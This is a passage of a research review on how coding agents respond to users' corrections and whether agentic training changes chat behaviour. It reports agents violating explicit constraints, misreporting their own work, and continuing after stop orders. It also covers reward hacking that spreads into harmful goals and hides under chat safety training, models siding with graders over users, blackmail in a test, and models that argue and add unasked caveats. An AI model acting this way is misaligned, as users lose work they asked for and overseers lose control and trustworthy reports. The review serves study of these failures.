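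Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for cases in which the collaboration broke down. They combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with logs from another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for breakdowns that became visible because a developer objected, and a second pass removed those that the logs didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, some of which belong to more than one category:

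| Type of breakdown | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |

Some agents kept asking for confirmation after repeated requests not to. Another agent only had to allow empty values in one database column, but turned the change into a full migration. But an agent that violates a constraint isn't always ignoring a correction, because the developer may have stated the constraint in the original request.

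Only 9.33 per cent of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49 per cent of those, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent. The outcome of the other episodes is unknown. Many may have ended well, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

The sample contains only breakdowns that a developer objected to and leaves out mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone complained, so it doesn't show that agents ignore nine corrections in ten. To measure that rate, researchers would need a sample of all corrections, including those that agents followed without further trouble.

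In some episodes, agents seem to acknowledge a constraint without satisfying it. In 27.56 per cent of the cases of misreporting, or about 6 per cent of all episodes, the agent said it had met a condition although the log contained evidence that it hadn't. Tang and colleagues attribute another 4.30 per cent to lost context, such as an agent deleting something the developer had asked it to keep. The true share could be higher, because they couldn't determine the cause of 26.85 per cent of episodes.

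Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of them. That share could have grown only because faulty code became rarer, so violations didn't necessarily become more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more reliably than it rewards following a developer's constraints.

### Remembering a correction and following it

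*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better memory is enough to make an agent follow past corrections. It used 19 coding tasks based on corrections that one user had made over about two months. The tasks contained 29 checks of whether the agent followed the user's preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files. The researchers removed each preference from the task and made it available in different ways. The table shows the average results for six models.

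| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories of past corrections, retrieved by a tool called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The full list of rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

Even when the models could see the full list, they violated 45 per cent of the preferences. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then didn't follow it, or treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Shortening the list didn't help, so its length probably wasn't the main problem. Checking the agent's behaviour against the rules helped considerably.

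TellOnce automates this remedy without retraining the model. When a user corrects the agent, the system works out what the user wants and whether the correction applies to one project or to all future work. It then compares the new rule with existing ones, so a later correction can replace an earlier one. Where possible, it also writes a check for the rule and tests it on examples before using it. During later tasks, the system can block an action that breaks a rule or ask the agent to revise its work. The user's current instructions take priority over remembered rules.

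If the migration user says "Never delete a table without a backup", TellOnce could turn this into a check on every deletion command, so the agent wouldn't have to remember the rule. For a vaguer request, such as explaining important trade-offs, another model has to judge whether the agent complied. If the system can't produce a reliable check, it keeps the rule only as advice.

On ClawArena, one of the two main benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 81.5 per cent of cases with the best competing memory system and in 39.2 per cent with TellOnce. Claude Haiku 4.5's violation rate fell only from 88.1 to 68.8 per cent. Task scores stayed about the same. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant rules as text without the checks, it violated a preference in 55.5 per cent of cases, so the checks accounted for a good part of the improvement.

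The corrections in these benchmarks came from simulated users whose preferences didn't change repeatedly over a long period. The benchmarks also test whether agents carry corrections into later tasks, but an agent might forget a correction within the same task. Zou and colleagues tried up to three messages within one task, and report that DeepSeek did slightly worse after the third than after the second. The difference is one task out of 165, too small to show that the third message made DeepSeek forget an earlier one.

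### How much correction an agent needs

Two agents can produce equally good code while demanding very different amounts of work from their users. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measured this with 109 tasks rebuilt from real coding sessions. A language model plays the original user and comments only when the agent's progress calls for it. The amount of correction in a session is

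$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

A correction states that something is wrong or missing, while a nudge only expresses doubt. A session with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6, and new requests don't count toward the score.

The averages ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 63 per cent of its runs, to 2.17 for MiniMax 2.7, which succeeded in 40 per cent. Across the seven models, the correlation between success and the need for correction was −0.92. Much of this correlation is expected, because faulty work lowers an agent's success rate and also gives the user something to correct.

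A low score is good for the user, but it doesn't show that the agent takes corrections well. An agent that makes one mistake and ignores two reminders before fixing it scores 3, as does an agent that makes three mistakes and fixes each one promptly. Counting repeated corrections separately would measure responsiveness better. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn.

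### Which finished steps to keep

After a change of plan, an agent has to decide which finished work is still useful. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, proposes that it keep, patch or discard each completed step. Patching means making a small repair instead of redoing the step. The table applies these options to three changes in the migration.

| Completed step | "Also record who last edited each row" | "Keep the old table after all" | "I meant the supplier records" |
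|---|---|---|---|
| Create the new tables | Patch: add a column | Keep | Discard |
| Write the copying script | Patch: copy the extra value | Keep | Patch if the formats are similar |
| Rehearse the copying | Discard: rehearse again | Keep | Discard |
| Switch half the code | Keep, if the code doesn't need the new value | Keep | Discard, and restore the old code |

The rehearsal shows why an agent can't judge each step in isolation. Its result was correct at the time, and the user's first message doesn't mention it, but the result is now out of date because the agent has changed the script that the rehearsal tested. If the user had changed something unrelated to the script, the result would still be valid. An agent that looked only at the rehearsal and the words of the message couldn't tell these two situations apart. It would sometimes rely on an outdated test if it always kept the result,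 or repeat work unnecessarily if it always discarded it. Chowdhury proves more generally that no fixed rule that looks at one step at a time can always be safe while keeping work to a minimum.

Chowdhury's solution divides the work. The language model answers one question, which is what kind of change the user has made. Ordinary software then uses a record of which steps depend on which requirements to work out the consequences. The result is measured as a share of the possible savings:

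$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{cost of restarting} - \text{cost of the method}}{\text{cost of restarting} - \text{lowest possible cost}}$$

If restarting the migration would take 100 minutes and the best repair would take 40, an agent that took 70 minutes would save 30 of the possible 60 minutes, or 50 per cent.

In 1,080 travel-planning cases built from CostBench, the best repair cost 43 per cent less than restarting. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of the possible savings when it judged one step at a time. When it only classified the user's change, it achieved all of the savings for changes in standard wording and about 90 per cent for changes in more natural language. An agent that kept all its earlier work was correct in only 67 per cent of cases, because it reused outdated work whenever the user had replaced the original preferences.

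In another experiment, GPT-5 continued a changed task in 120 runs. It succeeded 11 per cent of the time whether it started again or kept the finished work and the full conversation. Keeping the work but replacing the conversation with a summary of what was done and what remained raised the rate to 52 per cent. The old conversation may have led the model to keep returning to the abandoned request, much as Gemma stuck to answers it recognized as its own. However, if a summary left out the user's correction, the agent would forget it.

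The method depends on a complete record of what each step relied on. If another team has started reading from the new tables without telling the agent, the record will miss that dependency. When a step's dependencies aren't recorded, it is safest to assume that the step depends on everything, but this leads to more repeated work. Discarding a step also doesn't reverse its effects. The agent can decide that its switch to the new customer tables is no longer valid, but the company's code will keep reading from them until the agent changes it back. If the old table is already gone, classifying the message correctly won't restore it.

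### The missing experiment

To find out whether commitment makes agents worse at taking corrections, researchers should give the same agent different messages at the same point in the same task. They could save the files, database and conversation at step forty of a migration and continue from identical copies, each with one of these messages:

| Message | Right response |
|---|---|
| None | Finish the migration |
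| "Are you sure?" | Give reasons, perhaps check, and leave correct work in place |
| A true report of duplicate keys | Find the fault, repair the script and keep what is still valid |
| A false report of duplicate keys | Check the log and leave the script alone |
| "Keep the old table after all" | Cancel the deletion and finish the rest |
| "Stop" | Halt and remain halted |

They should repeat this early in the task, halfway through and just before the deletion. Each time, they should check that the message reached the model, then record its reply, its next actions and the final state of the database. Together, these would distinguish an agent that missed the message from one that agreed but did nothing, or one that complied and later forgot. For changed instructions, they should also run the task with the complete final request from the start, to show how hard it is without an interruption.

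Tests would need many trials, particularly for stop orders. If an agent ignores 1 per cent of stop orders, a test with 100 of them has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures. The test would need about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Existing work covers parts of this experiment. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes challenging each agent both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, which separates the agent's ability to tell whether the user is right from its general readiness to concede. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after a false accusation, and scores their actions instead of their replies. Bui compares valid and mistaken criticism of agents' work, Zou and colleagues cover changed instructions, and the shutdown experiments cover orders to stop.

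These studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results can't simply be combined to tell whether the agents that best protect correct work from a false accusation are also the most likely to carry on after "Stop". Researchers could test this by sending each agent matched messages of both kinds and comparing how often it does each. They could then check whether the two rates change together with further agentic training.

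## Does training for agent work change how a model behaves in chat?

Users usually can't see how a developer trained a model, so they compare releases and guess why the model changed. Bram Cohen (2026), who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, complains in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* that Anthropic's Claude models have become argumentative. He says the problem began with Claude Opus 4.7, eased a little in Opus 4.8 and became insufferable in Claude Fable. He describes a model that adds caveats about things nobody said and treats every exchange as a debate. When a web search settles a dispute about recent news in the user's favour, he says, the model raises less and less relevant points to get the last word.

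In a small comparison, Cohen also took questions that Fable had answered obnoxiously and put them to the older Opus 4.6, then told it what Fable had answered, without hinting at a preferred verdict. Opus 4.6 agreed that Fable's answers were obnoxious. But Cohen had picked answers that already seemed obnoxious, and a fair test would mix in ordinary answers from both models without labels. Users also disagree about which release was better. The blogger tobert had complained that Opus 4.6 was too absorbed in its tasks.

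OpenAI's models attract similar complaints. *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a post on the company's community forum, describes a model that sounds friendly but corrects claims the user never made. If the user writes that something is only one possible explanation, the model may reply that there could be others. In April 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained more broadly that newer models' assistant personas had become less coherent.

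These are all impressions of individual users, who are more likely to post when a model annoys them. They help decide what to measure, but they can't identify a cause, because each release differs from the last in many ways. Cohen offers four explanations, and the last column of the table adds a sign that would favour each one.

| Explanation | How it would make a model argue | What would favour it |
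|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model treats ordinary requests as attempts at misuse | It argues most about subjects close to dangerous ones |
| Clumsy training against sycophancy | The model learns to disagree more, whether or not it has a reason | It disputes true and false claims about equally often |
| Argumentative training text, such as Reddit threads | The model imitates people who want the last word | It argues before any reinforcement learning |
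| A focus on coding | Developers neglect conversation because coding has the benchmarks and the revenue | It argues more after training on coding tasks, with everything else unchanged |

Only the fourth explanation involves agentic training, and even then the cause might be what developers left out. Cohen is surest of this one, because Claude seems to have become worse at chatting as it became better at coding. But safety training and efforts against sycophancy probably changed over the same few releases, so they could also explain the trend. A commenter on the post suggests more specifically that models now spend longer on each training task and become less agreeable as a result, like people who spend too much time in their own heads.

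The model may also just be misreading people. Cohen finds that Fable often misunderstands a sentence and then argues against the misunderstanding, and the forum post blames the same fault in GPT-5.3 Instant. If a user reports duplicate keys in a database migration and the model thinks the user means duplicate column names, its reply will look stubborn even if it is willing to change its mind. Researchers could check for this by having the model restate the user's point before it answers.

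### What reinforcement learning makes more common

A model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in chat and in agent work, so training on a coding task can change how it answers a question about poetry. But it may not, because the same weights can produce different behaviour in different contexts. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models as collections of patterns, which are computations that influence what a model does and that particular contexts can activate. Agentic training might greatly strengthen a pattern such as "if a test fails, read the log" without that pattern ever being active in a conversation that doesn't involve tests.

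Carry-over to chat requires agentic training to strengthen a trait in the first place. Suppose a model shows some trait in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, and let $R_1$ be its average reward with the trait and $R_0$ its average reward without it. A simple equation from population genetics, the replicator equation, gives the change in that share during a short period of training as

$$\Delta p = k\,p\,(1-p)\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

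where $k$ depends on the training method. Suppose the trait is to guess at a missing detail instead of stopping to ask, and that guessing raises the model's success rate from 50 to 70 per cent. If it guesses in 10 per cent of attempts, the change is $0.018k$. If it guesses in 1 per cent, the change is only about $0.002k$, although guessing is just as profitable. A trait spreads quickly when it is both useful and already fairly common.

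The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation of this kind to predict how its model would change. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict the changes, but the predictions improved when the developers also included the behaviour's advantage under the reward. Using a constant fitted to one run, they predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

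Chance has more influence on whether a model learns a behaviour when that behaviour is rare. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working. The models had learned from a player who followed Bayes' rule, so the researchers knew exactly how far each new observation should outweigh past experience. At first the models hedged between the old rule and the new evidence, as the player had. Reinforcement learning turned the hedging into firm decisions in whichever direction the reward favoured. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with that action, and was about even with 35 such groups.

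Suppose a coding agent responds well to a user's correction in one attempt out of 1,000, earns the reward each time it does, and makes eight attempts at each task. About 0.8 per cent of groups that include a correction will contain a good response, so training would need roughly 4,400 of them to reach the threshold of 35 groups with a good response. The threshold depends on the training set-up, but an agent whose training contains no corrections will never reach it. Its training can't reward good responses to corrections or punish bad ones, so any change in how it treats users' objections has to come from something else it learned.

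### Strategies that work everywhere

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures separately so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly just argued about. It predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computation over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across many of them, such as working out what earns reward and then doing it.

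An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why variety has this effect. Suppose practising a general strategy in one environment strengthens it by 1 unit there and by 0.1 units in every other environment. With a single environment, the strategy gains 1 unit per round of practice. With 51, it gains 6 units in each environment per round, 1 from practice there and 5 from practice in the other 50. A trick that works in only one environment still gains 1. With a fixed amount of computation, both gain more slowly, but the general strategy still gains six times as fast.

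This result assumes that the general strategy brings some advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as more specific skills. *Physics of RL* also assumes that improving one way of solving a task doesn't improve the other, which it describes as probably unrealistic. A commenter added that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere, so a strategy that spreads isn't necessarily bad.

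Planning, checking results and trying again after an error help with nearly every long agent task, so these strategies would be the most likely to spread to chat. Arguing with users doesn't help if the tasks contain no users. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect extra planning in chat than extra arguing, unless the model learns to treat an objection as another error to overcome.

A model might also carry over a tendency to favour what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research reports that, in a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b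 to exploit flaws in its scoring raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 per cent.

Such a model would be stubborn or compliant in chat depending on what it believed graders wanted. It would concede when asked "Are you sure?" if it believed that they liked agreement, but it might dispute a correct objection if it believed that they penalised sycophancy. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) didn't find it when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning.

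### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason narrow training might change a model's behaviour broadly. A language model first learns to predict text written by and about many kinds of people, so it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, training the model on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply, and the same character appears in every setting.

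The best evidence that training on one task can change a model's behavior elsewhere comes from unusual cases. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The effect of the insecure code largely disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't imply malice.

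Agentic training might select a character in the same way, though ordinary coding work says much less about a person's character than deliberate sabotage does. Suppose the model could be playing a colleague who likes to consult or a contractor who prefers to work alone. If each training task in which the agent consults nobody is 1.1 times as likely from the contractor, 50 such tasks multiply the odds in the contractor's favour by

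$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

If the developer states in the prompts that nobody is available, both characters would carry on alone, so the ratio is 1 and the tasks give no evidence about which of them the model is playing. A developer worried about carry-over could therefore explain in each training prompt why the agent is working unsupervised. Training doesn't calculate these odds, but the example shows how a large number of weak hints could add up, and how a prompt could remove them.

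A contractor who dislikes interruptions might still take corrections well, since many such people fix a mistake as soon as someone points it out. The persona account therefore doesn't predict whether agentic training makes a model stubborn. That depends on what kind of persistent worker the model has learned about from its training text.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside several models by comparing their activations as the models played many different characters. The characters differed most in how close they were to the model's default Assistant. This supports the idea of a default character, but not the claim that one character governs every setting. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

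A model can also get its character from another model. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to imitate sample answers, often written by an older "teacher" model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two of Gemini's odd habits, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates, largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the habits, but deleting those prompts from the training data didn't.

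An argumentative chat model might therefore have picked up the trait from its teacher model before it attempted any agent tasks. If agentic training had made the teacher argumentative, though, the trait would still come from agent work, and a developer who looked only at the newest model's reinforcement learning wouldn't find the source.

### Changes in agents' habits

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, measured the habits of 80 models from published records of their work. They analysed a sample of 27,803 of the 345,667 records. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran each agent, they tested 318 features of the agents' actions and wording. They kept the 79 features that models showed reliably and across different kinds of task, and that differed between models. These fell into six groups, or traits.

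Five of the traits changed with the models' release dates. A correlation of 1 would mean a trait rose in perfect step with the date, and −1 would mean it fell in perfect step.

| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences | −0.36 |
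| Energetic | Narrates its work with remarks such as "Great, I can see" | −0.53 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 |

Newer agents thus plan more openly and write less as if they were working with someone. "Responsible" is a misleading name for the last trait, since a model could drop "please" and "thanks" and be just as answerable to its user. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agentic training caused the changes by rewarding terse work that follows a plan. That is plausible, particularly as models that planned more also completed more tasks. But newer models also differ from older ones in other ways, including size, data and safety training, and the researchers could not vary one factor at a time.

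The traits' stability across tasks does not prove that training always produces general habits, because the researchers had discarded the habits that varied. Of the 179 habits that models showed reliably within one kind of task, 61, or about a third, did not hold across different kinds.

In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect, because they trained copies of one model, Qwen3 4B, on different tasks. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student model makes its own attempts and a teacher model scores every token. Training then raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Each teacher had already been trained on its task with reinforcement learning.

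One copy learned to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text game in which the model gives commands to do things like go to a table or pick up a bowl. The researchers then tested it on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Its success rate there fell from 41.5 per cent before the training to 6.6 per cent after it.

After the training, the model often acted without waiting for customers to reply. It would write "Could you please provide your user ID?" and in the same output look up an account with a sample ID copied from the tool's documentation, which failed because no such user existed. In 55.8 per cent of its conversations, the model made at least one tool call that needed information or permission it had requested but not yet received, up from 0.5 per cent before the training. In the chores game a model learns things only by acting,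 so it had apparently learned to seek information from tools even when only a person could supply it.

After training, the student called tools too soon with customers. The teacher rarely did this, so the student wasn't copying it. On maths problems, the same training reduced the share of attempts in which the student used Python from 70.4 to 11.5 per cent, and its accuracy more than doubled, so it hadn't acquired a general tendency to use tools either. It is hard to explain both changes as a shift in a single trait.

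The effect also depended on the type of agent task. A copy trained to solve maths problems with Python improved on τ²-bench, from 41.5 to 51.0 per cent. When Kong and colleagues trained a model on both chores and customer service, it made none of the premature calls and succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time. Another remedy needed only the chore data. It left out the 5 per cent of tokens whose probability had risen least, or fallen, during the teacher's reinforcement learning. This raised customer-service accuracy from 11.5 to 29.9 per cent, though the model learned the chores less well.

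These experiments used one small model, and τ²-bench tests an agent that talks to customers, not open conversation. A large commercial model trained on many kinds of task may be much less fragile. But agentic training clearly damaged the model's dealings with people here, and adding people to the training prevented the damage.

### Training that doesn't spread

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that what a model learns in coding tasks can spread to other behavior more widely than what it learns in chat. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and to cooperate with malicious users. After Anthropic gave them safety training with ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in chat would have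 thought the problem was solved.

Other attempts to shape a model's character have also often failed to carry over to new settings. In a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, models trained to have particular character traits often didn't show them in email tasks. Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who set out the persona account, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

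Yet some training on conversations does change how a model behaves as an agent. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic trained older Claude models on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The models' misbehaviour as agents then fell to about zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The advice chats probably had a wider effect because they trained the models to use reasons that apply in many situations, while the direct training could succeed by teaching the right response to one type of scene.

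In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI rewarded a model for good traits, including honesty, concern for people's welfare and openness to correction, in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, science and law. OpenAI then tested the model on more than 50 benchmarks from outside those conversations, and it did better on most of them than a model given the same amount of ordinary training.

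In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this with open models and their own data because OpenAI hadn't released its conversations. The result held for GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subjects it hadn't trained on and was harder to push out of character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, or that the models had less room to improve.

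Whether training carries over to other settings therefore seems to depend on what the model is trained on, and probably on how much it has already learned. Lindsey's observation and OpenAI's result are compatible if most character training is too narrow to carry over and training on a broad mixture of realistic cases carries over better. Agentic training at the large developers is certainly extensive and may be varied enough to carry over too, but none of these experiments tested its effect on conversation.

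### Tone, initiative and correction

Complaints about argumentative models mix up three changes that could occur separately. Tone is how a model words its replies, and initiative is how much it does without asking. Response to correction is whether an objection changes the model's beliefs or actions when it should. For example, an agent that replies "Duplicates confirmed. Script fixed." is curt but has responded well to the report of duplicate keys, while one that thanks the user warmly and carries on copying has ignored the correction.

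The studies measured different combinations of these:

| Study | Training | Test | What it says about response to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Whatever each released model had received | Records of agent work | Nothing; the traits concern planning, analysis and wording |
| Kong and colleagues | Household chores, or maths with Python | Simulated customers, chores and maths | Response to feedback from the environment, but not to users' objections |
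| Højmark and colleagues | Reinforcement learning without safety training | Conflicts between a grader's wishes and other people's | Whose wishes the model follows, but not how it weighs evidence |
| Anthropic | Chats that give ethical advice | Fictional dilemmas for agents | Nothing directly; the test looks for harmful actions |
| OpenAI | Conversations that reward several good traits | A wide range of benchmarks | Openness to correction is one of the traits trained and measured |

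Kong and colleagues' result for feedback from the environment is encouraging, because training with tools apparently made the model somewhat better at learning from failure in a new setting. The copy trained on maths with Python was better at household chores in a game, which it had never practised. After the game returned "Nothing happens", its next action was different 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the original model, and it repeated itself less. In one task, the original model gave up after searching some empty drawers. The trained model found the bowl, tried to put it down in the wrong place, and moved to the right table when the game rejected the attempt.

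It is unclear whether a model would extend that skill from error messages to people. A user's report of duplicate keys resembles an error message, and a model that treats it as one should investigate. Tools don't return anything like "Are you sure?", so tool training gives less guidance on how to answer it. OpenAI's project covers correction by people, but it starts from conversations designed to teach the trait, so it can't show what happens to a model trained mostly in a code editor, without people.

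### One model, trained with and without agent tasks

To answer that, researchers could train several versions of one base model and change only the agentic part. All of them should imitate the same sample answers from the same teacher, so that inherited habits can't explain a difference. Each would then receive the same preference training, plus one of the following:

| Version | Additional training | What it helps to isolate |
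|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | Reinforcement learning on short problems without tools | The effect of reinforcement learning in general |
| C | Long tasks with tools and no messages from users | The effect of agent work |
| D | The same long tasks, with simulated users who object, correct and change their minds | The effect of leaving people out |

Versions B, C and D should use the same amount of computation. If B and C both became more argumentative than A, long tasks with tools wouldn't be the main cause. If C changed and D didn't, developers could keep their agent tasks and add people to them, as Kong and colleagues did with customer service.

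The researchers would then test each version in ordinary chat, without tools, using empty challenges, false evidence, valid corrections and changes of mind. They would also include conversations with no objection. People who don't know which version wrote a reply should rate its tone separately. Otherwise a terse model might be rated as stubborn merely because it sounded unfriendly.

Suppose version B gives in to 30 per cent of empty challenges and accepts 70 per cent of valid corrections. Version C could differ from it in several ways, and the bell-curve model of thresholds and judgement separates them:

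| Version C gives in to empty challenges | Version C accepts valid corrections | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | Agent work didn't change the response to objections |
| 10% | 41% | It raised the threshold for changing an answer |
| 10% | 75% | It improved judgement |
| 30% | 41% | It made judgement worse |

The researchers would need to train each version several times. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model learned a rare behaviour everywhere or not at all in a given training run. If training for agent work had an even chance of producing a trait, the trait would fail to appear in a single run half the time, but in all of five runs only about 3 per cent of the time.

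The order of training also matters, because commercial developers may finish with training on conversations, which could hide a change caused by agent work. Chat-style safety training hid the misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment in a similar way. The researchers should therefore test each version before and after any final chat training, in both chat and agent tasks.

Anyone can already take an easier first step with Olmo 3 by downloading the versions from before and after its reinforcement learning and raising the same objections with both. That comparison would measure the effect of rewarding checkable answers, but not the specific effect of training on long tasks with tools. The large developers could run a better test on their own models. They can save copies at several stages of a training run, as OpenAI did with o3, and could give each copy the same chat test before releasing the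 final one.
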